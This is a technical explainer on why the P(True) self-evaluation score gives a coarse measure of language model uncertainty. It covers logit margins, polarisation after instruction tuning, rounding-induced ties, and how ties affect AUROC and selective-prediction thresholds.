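# Why asking a language model whether its answer is true gives a coarse measure of uncertainty

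## What P(True) is and what an uncertainty score is for

P(True) is a confidence score for a language model's answers. To compute it, a user asks the model a question, then shows the model its own answer and asks whether that answer is true. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "True". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, and researchers often compare newer uncertainty measures with it.

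Language models write false answers as fluently as true ones, so people want a measure of uncertainty. A useful score would be lower for answers that are more likely to be false. Song, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inv-Entropy* that P(True) is too coarse to do this well because it is binary. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how the score is computed.

### From logits to probabilities

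A language model builds its text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function with the name softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. *JET* (2026), a paper on scoring candidate answers, gives the standard formula. In simplified notation, with z(v) for the logit of token v, it reads:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

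The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The model usually picks its next token at random according to these probabilities, and the sampling temperature controls how random the choice is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax. If there are only two possible tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the gap between the logits doubles and the probability rises to 0.98. At 2, the gap halves and the probability falls to 0.73. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution and make the text more varied. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of picking the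 top token approaches 1.

### One question from start to finish

Kadavath and colleagues illustrate their procedure with the question of who was the first president of the United States. The model first answers freely, and in their example it writes a sentence naming George Washington. A second prompt repeats the question, presents that sentence as a proposed answer, and offers the options (A) for True and (B) for False. The prompt ends where the choice should come, and the researchers read the probabilities that the model assigns to "(A)" and "(B)" there. P(True) is the probability of "(A)".

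P(True) uses a separate question instead of the token probabilities of the original answer because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability between them, so a low figure for either may reflect only the existence of the other. A choice between two lettered options avoids this problem. Kadavath and colleagues had also found that their largest models gave trustworthy probabilities on multiple-choice questions in this lettered format, and they used the same format for self-evaluation.

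They also tried richer prompts, including one that shows the model five of its own sampled answers before it judges one of them. In an example that asks for the third US president, the samples are Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model judges whether "James Monroe" is true. Seeing the samples helped considerably on tasks with short answers, but less on programming and mathematical word problems, where answers are long.

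With two options, the softmax takes a simple form. Write the logit for "True" as ℓ(T) and the logit for "False" as ℓ(F). Then

P(True) = exp(ℓ(T)) / (exp(ℓ(T)) + exp(ℓ(F))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ(T) − ℓ(F))))

The difference ℓ(T) − ℓ(F) is the logit margin, and the function 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. In short:

P(True) = sigmoid(logit margin)

A margin of zero gives a P(True) of 0.5, a margin of 2 gives 0.88, and a margin of −2 gives 0.12. A larger margin always gives a larger P(True).

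Implementations differ in detail. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses the words "True" and "False" instead of letters. It takes the highest logit among four spellings of "True" (upper or lower case, with or without a leading space), subtracts the highest among the matching spellings of "False", and applies the sigmoid. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), which tests models that also process images, applies a softmax to the logits of the two answer options, which is equivalent to taking the sigmoid of their difference.

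A more important difference is whether to normalise. The formula above includes only the two options, but the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, and some may go to words like "The" or "Yes". *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) describes both a raw score, which is the probability of "True", and a normalised score, which divides that probability by the sum for "True" and "False". The two scores can rank answers differently. If one answer gets 0.60 for "True" and 0.20 for "False", and another gets 0.55 and 0.05, the first has the higher raw score (0.60 against 0.55) but the lower normalised score (0.75 against 0.92). The two scores are nearly equal when "True" and "False" together have almost all the probability. Only the normalised score exactly equals the sigmoid of the margin.

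Some software reports uncertainty instead of confidence. The documentation of the *lm_polygraph.estimators.p_true module* in LM-Polygraph, a toolkit for measuring uncertainty, defines the score as the negative logarithm of the probability of "True". This score ranks answers in exactly the reverse order of that probability.

### What users want from the number

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) lists abstention and passing hard questions to a stronger model as the first uses for a reliable confidence score. Both require a threshold above which the system answers and below which it abstains or passes the question on. Answering only above a threshold is usually called selective prediction. Other users want a ranking. For example, an editor with a thousand machine-written answers and time to check fifty would like to check the fifty most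 doubtful.

These two users need different amounts of detail. Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) partly by keeping only the answers that scored above 0.5. Those answers were correct substantially more often than the full set, and the gap grew with model size. This is good evidence that the score carries information about correctness, but not that it is fine-grained. A cut at 0.5 uses only whether "True" was more probable than "False", so a plain yes or no would have passed the same test. The editor's task requires a finer score, as does a threshold that someone can move from 0.5 to 0.9 as the stakes rise.

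Researchers judge confidence scores on two properties that are easily confused. One is calibration, which is how closely the scores match the observed frequency of correct answers. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are right. To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its share of correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, and Matta and colleagues use twenty bins of equal width.

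Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. It is commonly measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being correct. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, describe selective prediction on question-answering datasets as the current standard for comparing uncertainty methods, and AUROC as the measure researchers most often use for it.

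A score can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Matta and colleagues show this with a constant score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, and every answer receives a score of 0.7. The calibration error is zero because exactly 70% of the answers are correct. But every pair of answers ties, so AUROC is 0.5. A threshold of 0.6 lets all 100 answers through and a threshold of 0.8 lets none through, so the score doesn't help the editor choose which answers to check.

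In the reverse case, each of the 70 correct answers gets a score of 0.52 and each of the 30 incorrect ones gets 0.51. Calibration is very poor, since the answers at 0.52 are all right and the answers at 0.51 are all wrong, but AUROC is a perfect 1. This score also has only two distinct values, yet it separates the correct answers from the incorrect ones, so having few values is a different fault from being mistaken about which answers are correct.

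Experiments also show that calibration and discrimination can change separately. When Kadavath and colleagues put more worked examples in the prompt, this mainly improved calibration and changed AUROC less. Yeom and colleagues found roughly the opposite when they separately varied the languages of the question, the answer and the true-or-false instruction across ten models. Matching the answer's language to the question's or the instruction's raised AUROC on two of their three benchmarks in nearly every model, but did not improve calibration on either of those two.

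The formula for P(True) explains why correcting its calibration can leave its ranking of answers unchanged. Kadavath and colleagues found that training a model on human feedback had left its probabilities badly calibrated on multiple-choice and similar tests, and that recomputing them at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem. The same correction lowers P(True) from 0.99 to 0.88 for a margin of 5 and from 0.95 to 0.77 for a margin of 3, but the order stays the same. The criticism that P(True) is overconfident may therefore be justified, but it is different from the one Song and colleagues make.

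### The charge that P(True) is binary

Song and colleagues propose an uncertainty measure, Inv-Entropy, which rephrases a question several times and analyses how the model's answers vary with the wording. They compared it with seven existing methods, including P(True). One test checked whether a method's uncertainty score rises with the sampling temperature, and P(True) did badly. They argue that methods like P(True) fail "due to their binary nature, which fundamentally lacks granularity".

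Granularity here means how many distinct values a score takes in practice and how evenly the cases spread over them. The argument seems to be that P(True) is a poor uncertainty score because it comes from a question with two possible answers, and so takes two values, or close to two. A good score should reflect small changes in uncertainty, and a score with so few values cannot. If P(True) really does take only two values, the rest of the argument is hard to dispute.

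Kadavath and colleagues defined P(True) as a probability, so "binary" is the wrong description of the score as they defined it. It can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 even though the question has only two possible answers, just as a forecaster asked whether it will rain tomorrow can reply 30% or 35%.

P(True) as people use it may still be a coarse measure, because there is more than one way to get a number from the true-or-false question. The definition calls for the probability reading, which is the model's token probability for "True". This requires access to the model's internal probabilities, so LM-Polygraph restricts its standard version to models that provide them. Where a company offers only the finished text, a user sees just the verdict, the single word or option that the model returns. The hard reading uses that verdict as the score, so it has exactly two possible values. The sampled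 reading falls between the probability and hard readings. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) describes it for such closed models as asking for the verdict several times and taking the share of "True" answers.

Song and colleagues ran their main comparison on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that they treat as a black box. Their appendix lists the prompts for the experiments but includes none for P(True), so it is unclear which reading their figures are based on. On the hard reading, their description would be literally correct. It could also apply to the probability reading, since a continuous scale is of little use if the model's scores stay at the ends. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that many models gave P(True) scores close to 1 and made little use of the values in between.

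## How the yes-or-no format produces few distinct scores

P(True) can lose fine distinctions at two points. A user who records only the verdict discards any detail in the model's probabilities. Those probabilities may also hold little detail, because many models put nearly all of their probability on one of the two words. Philip Müller and colleagues call this polarisation in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. We can work out how much detail each reading can lose by counting the possible scores, but the degree of polarisation must be measured, and it varies a good deal from model to model.

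### How many values each reading allows

The hard reading has only two possible values. If the model returns its more probable word, the hard reading is equivalent to splitting the probability reading at 0.5. Answers with a P(True) of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "True", while an answer with 0.49 becomes "False". An editor who applies the hard reading to a thousand answers might get groups of 700 and 300, with no ranking within either group.

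The sampled reading allows N + 1 values, since the number of "True" verdicts can be anything from 0 to N. Ten verdicts give eleven possible scores: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If the verdicts are independent and each has a probability p of being "True", the chance of getting exactly k of them is

P(k) = [N! / (k! (N − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

The probability of a perfect score, where k equals N, is p^N. With ten samples, an answer whose true P(True) is 0.95 gets a perfect score about 60% of the time (0.95^10), and an answer at 0.99 does so about 90% of the time. Both get a perfect score in 54% of cases, and rarer ties, such as nine each, bring the share of ties to 57%. The answer at 0.99 scores higher in only 37% of cases, and in the remaining 6% the answer at 0.95 scores higher by chance.

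The scale is shortest where a confident model needs it most:

| True P(True) | Chance that all ten verdicts are "True" | Average number of verdicts per "False" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 5 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 10 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 20 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 100 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 1,000 |

Ten verdicts are usually enough to rank an answer with a 0.5 chance of a "yes" below one with a 0.8 chance, because the expected counts are five and eight. Separating 0.95 from 0.99 takes many more. With 100 verdicts, the expected counts are 95 and 99, with standard deviations of about 2.2 and 1.0, so the order usually comes out right, but each answer requires 100 queries.

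At a sampling temperature of zero, the model returns the same verdict every time, so repeated sampling gives no more information than a single verdict. At a temperature T above zero, the share of "True" verdicts estimates sigmoid(margin / T), so sampling at different temperatures estimates different quantities.

A score with few possible values can still be well calibrated. Müller and colleagues also tested a method whose score is the share of ten sampled answers that agree with one another. This score also has only eleven possible values, so they drew its calibration plots with eleven bins. The method was still the best calibrated of the four in their benchmark.

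Scores based on the model's token probabilities have no such limit in principle, though software computes them in different ways. CVS Health's *P(True)*, a documentation page for the company's uncertainty toolkit, describes a version that asks for the verdict and then looks up the probability of the word the model returned. The score is that probability if the word is "True", or one minus that probability if it is "False". This method needs the service to return the probability of only one token, and when the two words share nearly all the probability, the score is nearly the same whichever one the model produces.

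When words other than "True" and "False" get a noticeable share of the probability, the method can give an answer judged false a higher score than one judged true. For example, if "True" gets 0.41 and "False" gets 0.40, the verdict is "True" and the score is 0.41. If the two figures are swapped, the verdict is "False" and the score is 1 − 0.41, or 0.59. This fault is unrelated to the coarseness of the scores, and it disappears as the probability of other words falls to zero.

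### Which models return token probabilities

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) sorts 46 uncertainty measures by the access they require. It classes P(True) as white-box, meaning that it needs the model's logits or internal states, but P(True) needs this access only when the score is the probability the model assigns to "True".

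Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters, can read the logits directly. All ten models that Yeom and colleagues tested are open-weight, as are those in the benchmark by Müller and colleagues. But the software that runs the model may return only part of the distribution. Müller's team used vLLM, which gave them the 20 most probable tokens at each position. They had to drop the pretrained version of Google's Gemma 3 from one experiment because its answer letters were not among those 20. A truncated list could also create ties in P(True). If "False" is missing and the software counts its probability as zero, the normalised score is exactly 1 whatever the actual margin.

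Users of a commercial model see only what the company chooses to return. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, supports neither a custom temperature nor log probabilities, from which users could calculate the token probabilities. Users also cannot switch off the model's reasoning. Someone who asks GPT-6 Astra whether an answer is true therefore gets a verdict without a probability, and can repeat the question only at the temperature OpenAI has set. The 17 November entry for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol does not mention log probabilities.

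Some of OpenAI's older models return more. In a thread on its developer forum, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirms that GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that does not reason before answering, can return the 20 most probable tokens. Support varies among the GPT-5 models. A contributor to another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message indicating that log probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models.

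The user who started the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* got token probabilities from GPT-5.1 by setting the reasoning effort to "none", but the list came back empty when the user also switched on structured outputs, which force the reply into a fixed format. This is inconvenient for P(True) because a fixed format is the obvious way to guarantee that the reply is only "True" or "False".

Several later models still have the setting that this user relied on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* guide, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept a reasoning effort of "none", while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. A model that allows reasoning to be turned off may still not provide log probabilities, so users have to check each model. Where log probabilities are missing, Song and colleagues' criticism holds for any single query.

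### Why probabilities crowd near 0 and 1

Even with access to the probabilities, the score can be coarse, because the model may put 0.9999 on one word and almost nothing on the other. The question does not always produce such extreme probabilities. When Kadavath and colleagues asked their pretrained models to judge their own answers without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically close to 0.5. They suggest that a model's own answers often fall near its boundary between valid and invalid, which makes them harder to judge than options written by people.

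P(True) scores can also cluster near 0.5 rather than near 0 or 1. Logit margins between −0.4 and 0.4 all give a P(True) between 0.40 and 0.60. Keeping only the more likely answer would be especially harmful for a model with such scores, because it would turn 0.49 and 0.51 into opposite verdicts.

The model trained on human feedback, by contrast, gave overly extreme probabilities, which had to be softened with a temperature of 2.5. Kadavath and colleagues were not surprised, because reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good outputs) tends to concentrate a model's predictions on the outputs that earn the most reward.

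Pretraining favours a probability that matches how often a verdict is right, while rewarding correct verdicts favours always giving the likelier one. Suppose that, for questions of a certain kind, "True" is the right verdict 80% of the time, and the model says "True" with probability p. Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that followed, so the average penalty is −0.8 log(p) − 0.2 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.8. If the model instead earns one point for each correct verdict, the average reward is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p, which is highest at p = 1. Real training mixes several objectives, so p need not reach 1.

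A single temperature of 2.5 worked on three evaluations, so the damage in that model was close to multiplying every margin by the same factor. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could correct. Developers have since trained their models much more intensively.

The first experiment by Müller and colleagues provides much broader evidence. They tested base models, which have had only pretraining; instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to follow instructions; and reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They gave each model 25,316 multiple-choice questions from four datasets, ranging from general exam questions to graduate-level science, and asked for a single letter from A to D. The confidence score was the probability of the chosen letter at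 a temperature of 1.

These probabilities had to be normalised over the four letters to make the comparison fair. With the chosen prompt, instruction-tuned models put an average of 99% of their probability on the letters, but base models put only 24% there. Raw probabilities would have made the base models look far less certain only because they did not follow the format.

Many of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, so their scores barely varied from question to question. Mistral's models were an exception. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and ended with probabilities near 0 or 1. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 considered several options, and their final probabilities stayed spread out, but their chains of reasoning were much longer.

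Müller and colleagues hypothesize that differences in training are the most likely explanation, since the reasoning models group by developer. The support for this is thin because the experiment includes only six reasoning models from four developers. Magistral rarely stopped reasoning on its own, so the researchers cut off its reasoning at 4,096 tokens and added a sentence telling it to respond with a single letter. That instruction might well have made the model seem more decided than it would have otherwise, so its result also needs some care.

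Reasoning models raise a problem specific to reading the probability of the final token. That probability depends on the chain of reasoning before it, which may already have reached a conclusion. Suppose seven chains in ten end with a P(True) of 0.999 and three end with 0.001. Any single run looks almost certain, though the average over many runs is 0.70. The uncertainty is in which chain the model happens to write, so one reading of the final token misses it. For such a model, repeated verdicts could give more information than a single probability.

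Müller's base and tuned models differ in more than their tuning, at least across developers. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three matched pairs, each consisting of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Their measure is the entropy of the probabilities over the answer options:

H = −Σ p(j) log p(j) / log M

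Here p(j) is the normalised probability of option j, and M is the number of options. The result is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when the options share it equally. It fell in all nine comparisons:

| Model | ARC-Easy, base → tuned | MMLU, base → tuned | CommonsenseQA, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.235 → 0.127 | 0.430 → 0.131 | 0.268 → 0.076 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.215 → 0.117 | 0.680 → 0.328 | 0.736 → 0.268 |
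| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.188 → 0.173 | 0.608 → 0.457 | 0.362 → 0.216 |

Suppose a question has four options, and the three less likely ones share the remaining probability equally. An entropy of 0.430 then corresponds to a probability of about 85% on the top option, and 0.131 to about 97%.

The tuned models' accuracy did not always rise with their confidence. Mistral's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 57.4% to 69.2%. On MMLU, however, Qwen's accuracy went from 71.8% to 71.7% and Mistral's from 59.6% to 59.7%, while their calibration errors rose from 4.4 to 21.3 and from 1.2 to 22.3 percentage points, respectively. Proskurina and colleagues found a higher calibration error after tuning in all nine comparisons.

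Mistral-7B shows two of the largest falls in entropy in the table, but these do not necessarily contradict Müller's finding that Mistral's models escape polarisation. Tuned Mistral still has an entropy of 0.328 on MMLU, well above tuned Qwen's 0.131, and the two teams tested different Mistral models. Both results are consistent with instruction tuning generally pushing probabilities towards 0 and 1, though much further in some models than in others.

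An earlier comparison of older models fits the same pattern. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) tested how well models sort sentences from medical abstracts into four types of causal claim. On a version of the entropy measure with a maximum of 1.39, the base models Pythia-7B and Pythia-12B both scored 1.32, so they spread their probability almost evenly across the four types. The Dolly models, which are instruction-tuned Pythia models, scored 0.91 and 0.53 at the same two sizes. All four models were right about a quarter of the time or less, roughly what guessing would achieve, so the tuning increased confidence without improving accuracy.

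The most extreme model in that study was a Qwen-7B that gave most of its answers more than 95% probability and got 32.8% of them right. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues count it as instruction-tuned, but their name for it includes "base". It is therefore weaker evidence about tuning than the Dolly models.

### What P(True) itself looks like in recent models

All three experiments measured probabilities for answer options, not P(True). A model may divide its probability between options B and C and still give "True" a high probability when B alone is the proposed answer. There is some reason to expect polarisation in P(True) as well, since it also comes from a choice between labels. Müller and colleagues cite an earlier study by André Cruz and colleagues (2024), which found that instruction tuning polarised scores in two-way classification, a task closer to a true-or-false question.

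When Müller's team applied P(True) to long scientific answers, most of their twelve models clearly polarised towards either "True" or "False". Scores that cluster at both ends are close to binary, while scores that cluster at only one end are closer to a constant and so are worse for telling answers apart.

Yeom and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode turned off, on 34,560 short answers to factual questions, giving the true-or-false instruction in English. The median P(True) was 1.000 to three decimals, so at least half of the scores were 0.9995 or higher, a logit margin of at least 7.6. Only 50.2% of the answers were correct. Yet the score separated correct from incorrect answers well, with an AUROC of 0.862.

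The figures do not establish that the crowded scores near 1 are in a useful order, because a purely binary score could also have an AUROC of 0.862. This would happen if 86.2% of the correct answers and 13.8% of the incorrect ones got a 1, and the rest got a 0. The result does show that heavily crowded scores can still separate correct answers from incorrect ones well. The useful information may lie in fine differences near 1 or mostly in which end of the scale an answer is near.

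The same model's scores depended heavily on the prompt. Yeom and colleagues had it judge the same answers again with the template for Qwen3's reasoning mode, without letting it write any reasoning. The median score fell from 1.000 to 0.516 and calibration error fell from 0.236 to 0.143, but AUROC dropped to 0.572, not far above guessing. The scores were less extreme but much worse at ranking the answers, so comparing the two templates only by how extreme their scores were would have favored the template that ranked them worse.

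Scores for individual answers can also fall all along the scale. In one of Yeom's examples, a model correctly answers in French that the Great Fire of London took place from 2 to 6 September 1666. Its P(True) is 1.00 when the true-or-false instruction is in English or French, 0.18 in Korean, 0.03 in Japanese, 0.0001 in Chinese and 0.00000003 in Hindi. The researchers chose this example for its unusually wide range, so it is weak evidence about the typical case, but it shows that the probability reading can produce more than two numbers. The variation doesn't help a user, though, because the answer is equally correct every time.

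### Why crowded scores are not yet tied

Two answers tie when they have exactly the same score. Polarisation alone does not produce ties. For example, logit margins of 6, 8 and 10 give P(True) values of 0.9975, 0.9997 and 0.99995, which are nearly identical but still in the same order as the margins.

A larger margin always gives a larger P(True), because exp(−x) falls as x rises, and so 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) rises. Dividing two margins by the same positive constant leaves the larger one larger, so the scores keep their order too. Rescaling by one constant can therefore spread the scores out without changing the position of a single answer:

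| Logit margin | P(True) | P(True) after dividing the margin by 2.5 | P(True) after dividing the margin by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

AUROC is therefore the same in every column, and the wider spacing adds no information about which answers are correct. It doesn't help a user set a better threshold either, because accepting answers above 0.90 after dividing by 2.5 selects the same answers as accepting those above 0.996 before.

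The constant has to be the same for every answer. Dividing a margin of 6 by 2 and a margin of 8 by 4 gives 3 and 2, which reverses their order. The proof also requires that there be only two options. If a model gives two options 0.50 each on one question, and gives four options 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 on another, the first question has the higher top probability. At half the temperature, the first question's top probability is still 0.50, but the second's rises to 0.57. A change of temperature can therefore change how questions rank by confidence when there are four answer letters, but not when the only options are "True" and "False".

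Müller and colleagues are much more pessimistic about polarised scores. They write that a polarised model "has lost any discriminative signal", and that recalibration cannot recover the lost information. They argue that once margins grow very large, the differences between them are mostly noise. Part of this is right, since rescaling keeps the scores in the same order and so cannot correct a random one.

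But polarisation by itself does not show that the scores have lost their information about uncertainty. Crowded scores may still rank answers well, and checking this requires a measure of ranking such as AUROC. Müller and colleagues judged the methods by calibration and did not use AUROC as a criterion. They also kept the temperature fixed throughout, so they did not test their claim that rescaling would not help. Adjusting a single temperature restored most of the calibration of Anthropic's human-feedback model, and Qwen3-8B ranked answers well despite its median score of 1.000.

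Rounding is what turns crowding into real ties. Someone who saves P(True) to two decimal places records all three scores from the table as 1.00. At three places they become 0.998, 1.000 and 1.000. Computers round as well, because they store each number with a limited count of binary digits. Many language models run in bfloat16, a compact format that keeps eight significant binary digits. The largest number below 1 that it can represent is about 0.996, so it stores any probability above roughly 0.998 as exactly 1. The point at which different margins merge depends on the format:

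| How the software stores P(True) | Margin above which the stored score is exactly 1 |
|---|---|
| Two decimal places | 5.3 |
| bfloat16 | 6.2 |
| Three decimal places | 7.6 |
| 16-bit half precision | 8.3 |
| Four decimal places | 9.9 |
| 32-bit single precision | 17.3 |
| 64-bit double precision | 37.4 |

Rounding scores to two decimal places in a spreadsheet can create more ties than storing them in a compact number format. If a model's scores cluster near 0 and 1, researchers could get a long ranked list in one study and a large block of ties in another from the same model, depending only on how they saved the results.

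Floating-point formats represent numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1. Even bfloat16 can represent a value like the 0.00000003 in Yeom's French example, but 1 minus that value, 0.99999997, is at the limit of what single precision can distinguish from 1. As confidence rises, "True" verdicts therefore round to the same score long before "False" verdicts do. Storing the probability of "False" for the most confident answers would preserve distinctions that are lost when storing the probability of "True".

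Rounding can also lose precision earlier, in the logits. If the software stores them in bfloat16, a logit between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of 0.125. Margins between two such logits are then also multiples of 0.125, so answers whose exact margins differ by less than that may tie before the probabilities are computed. Converting the logits to a more precise format afterwards does not restore the lost digits. Yeom and colleagues ran their models in bfloat16 and did not measure the effect on ties, so it is unclear how many of Qwen3-8B's scores near 1 were distinct.

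## What ties do to the ranking of answers

If two answers have the same score, the score gives no reason to trust one more than the other. How much this matters depends on how many answers tie and what the user wants to do with them. The simplest case is the hard reading of P(True), which uses only the verdict.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. When asked whether each answer is true, it says "True" to 630 of the correct answers and 150 of the incorrect ones:

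| Verdict | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | 630 | 150 | 780 |
| "False" | 70 | 150 | 220 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

### How AUROC counts ties

AUROC compares every correct answer with every incorrect one, which makes 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs here. The correct answer scores higher only when the model said "True" to it and "False" to the incorrect one, which happens in 630 × 150 = 94,500 pairs, or 45%. The incorrect answer scores higher in 70 × 150 = 10,500 pairs, or 5%. The other 105,000 pairs, or 50%, are ties, and in most of them the model said "True" to both answers.

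Counting each tie as half gives

AUROC = P(correct scores higher) + ½ × P(tie) = 0.45 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.70

The half represents a coin toss. Someone who put each tied pair in a random order would get half of them right on average.

For a score with two values, the formula becomes much simpler. Let t be the true-positive rate, the share of correct answers that get "True", and let n be the true-negative rate, the share of incorrect answers that get "False". Then

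P(correct scores higher) = t × n

P(tie) = t × (1 − n) + (1 − t) × n

AUROC = tn + ½ (t + n − 2tn) = (t + n) / 2

So the AUROC of a two-valued score is the average of t and n. Here t is 630/700 = 0.9 and n is 150/300 = 0.5, so the AUROC is again 0.70.

John Muschelli (2019) proves this result in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* and checks whether statistical software agrees with it. On a small table of 169 cases, half credit for ties gives an AUC of 0.604 and no credit gives 0.364. Four R packages, Python's scikit-learn and SAS all returned 0.604. One Stata command also returned 0.604, but another returned 0.364. In the example of 1,000 answers, the two methods would give 0.70 and 0.45.

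Half credit for ties seems fairer for comparing a verdict with a continuous score, provided that researchers also report how many pairs tie. Muschelli thinks half credit can make a binary score look better than it is, and prefers to give ties no credit. Under that rule, however, a constant score would get an AUROC of 0 while random numbers would get about 0.5, although neither carries any information about correctness.

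A single AUROC can also describe very different scores. All four of these two-valued scores have an AUROC of 0.70 on the same 1,000 answers:

| Correct answers marked "True" | Incorrect answers marked "True" | Answers kept | Accuracy of kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 630 | 150 | 780 | 80.8% |
| 490 | 90 | 580 | 84.5% |
| 350 | 30 | 380 | 92.1% |
| 280 | 0 | 280 | 100% |

A user who can't tolerate errors would want the last score, and one who needs many answers might want the first. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) makes the same point about AUROC in general, noting that methods with equal values can differ in how concentrated their errors are among the most confident predictions.

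### What a finer score could add

Suppose a finer score for the 1,000 answers still places every "True" answer above every "False" one but also orders the answers within each group. If it orders every tied pair correctly, AUROC rises to 0.95. In the remaining 5% of pairs, the model called the incorrect answer "True" and the correct one "False", so reordering answers within the groups can't fix them. If the finer score orders every tied pair incorrectly, AUROC falls to 0.45.

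We can't tell from the verdicts alone where in this range the finer score's AUROC would fall. If the score's extra digits were random, AUROC would stay at about 0.70. A coarse score therefore limits what we can learn about the model's uncertainty, but a mediocre AUROC is not evidence that the format discarded more detailed information, since the model may not have had any.

The editor who can check only 50 of the 1,000 answers faces the same uncertainty. Choosing at random from the 220 "False" answers, the editor would find 34 errors on average, compared with 15 when choosing from all 1,000. A finer score that breaks the ties among the 220 could raise the number of errors found to 50, or lower it to zero if it ranked the correct answers as the least likely to be true.

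*B-CARE* (Sabbaghan and Caragea, 2026) measures whether the finer information exists in stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text supports or opposes something. A separate language model rates the evidence for each possible stance from 0 to 3, without seeing the original model's choice. The risk score is the highest rating among the other stances minus the rating for the chosen one, so it has seven possible values, from −3 to 3. A binary score computed from the same ratings records only whether the chosen stance was rated higher than every other.

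The seven-valued score ranked errors better than the binary score in all 12 combinations of dataset and model, with an average AUROC of 0.735 against 0.654, so the binary score discarded useful information here. But when Sabbaghan and Caragea asked for ratings with decimals instead of whole numbers, the average AUROC stayed the same to three decimal places. Decimals helped on tweets about COVID-19 and hurt on a dataset covering topics such as atheism and climate change. In a separate comparison, the rating model's token probabilities did about as well as the seven-valued score (0.761 against 0.760). In this task, most of the benefit came from having a few grades instead of two, and a continuous scale added little on average.

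### Few values mean few thresholds

Ties also restrict selective prediction. With the hard reading, the only useful choice in the example is to keep the 780 "True" answers, of which 80.8% are correct. If an application requires 95% accuracy, no threshold reaches it. With a finer score that ordered the "True" answers perfectly, the system could keep 663 answers (630 correct and 33 incorrect) and just reach 95%.

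*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) states the general rule that a score with V distinct values allows at most V different ways to set the threshold, however well it ranks. Recalibrating the score does not add any.

Researchers often show the available choices with an accuracy-rejection curve. As *PredictaBoard* (2025) describes it, the curve plots the accuracy of the answers the system keeps against the share it rejects. It starts at the model's overall accuracy and ends, by convention, at 100% when the system rejects everything. The curve for the example has only three points: 70% accuracy with nothing rejected, 80.8% with 22% rejected, and the conventional 100% with everything rejected.

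A user could try to get past the last real threshold by rejecting some of the "True" answers at random. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classification, gives a formula for the result. Suppose that t answers, including a errors, score above a tied group, and that the group contains g answers, including b errors. If the system keeps all t answers and a random j from the group, the expected error rate is

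(a + j × b/g) / (t + j)

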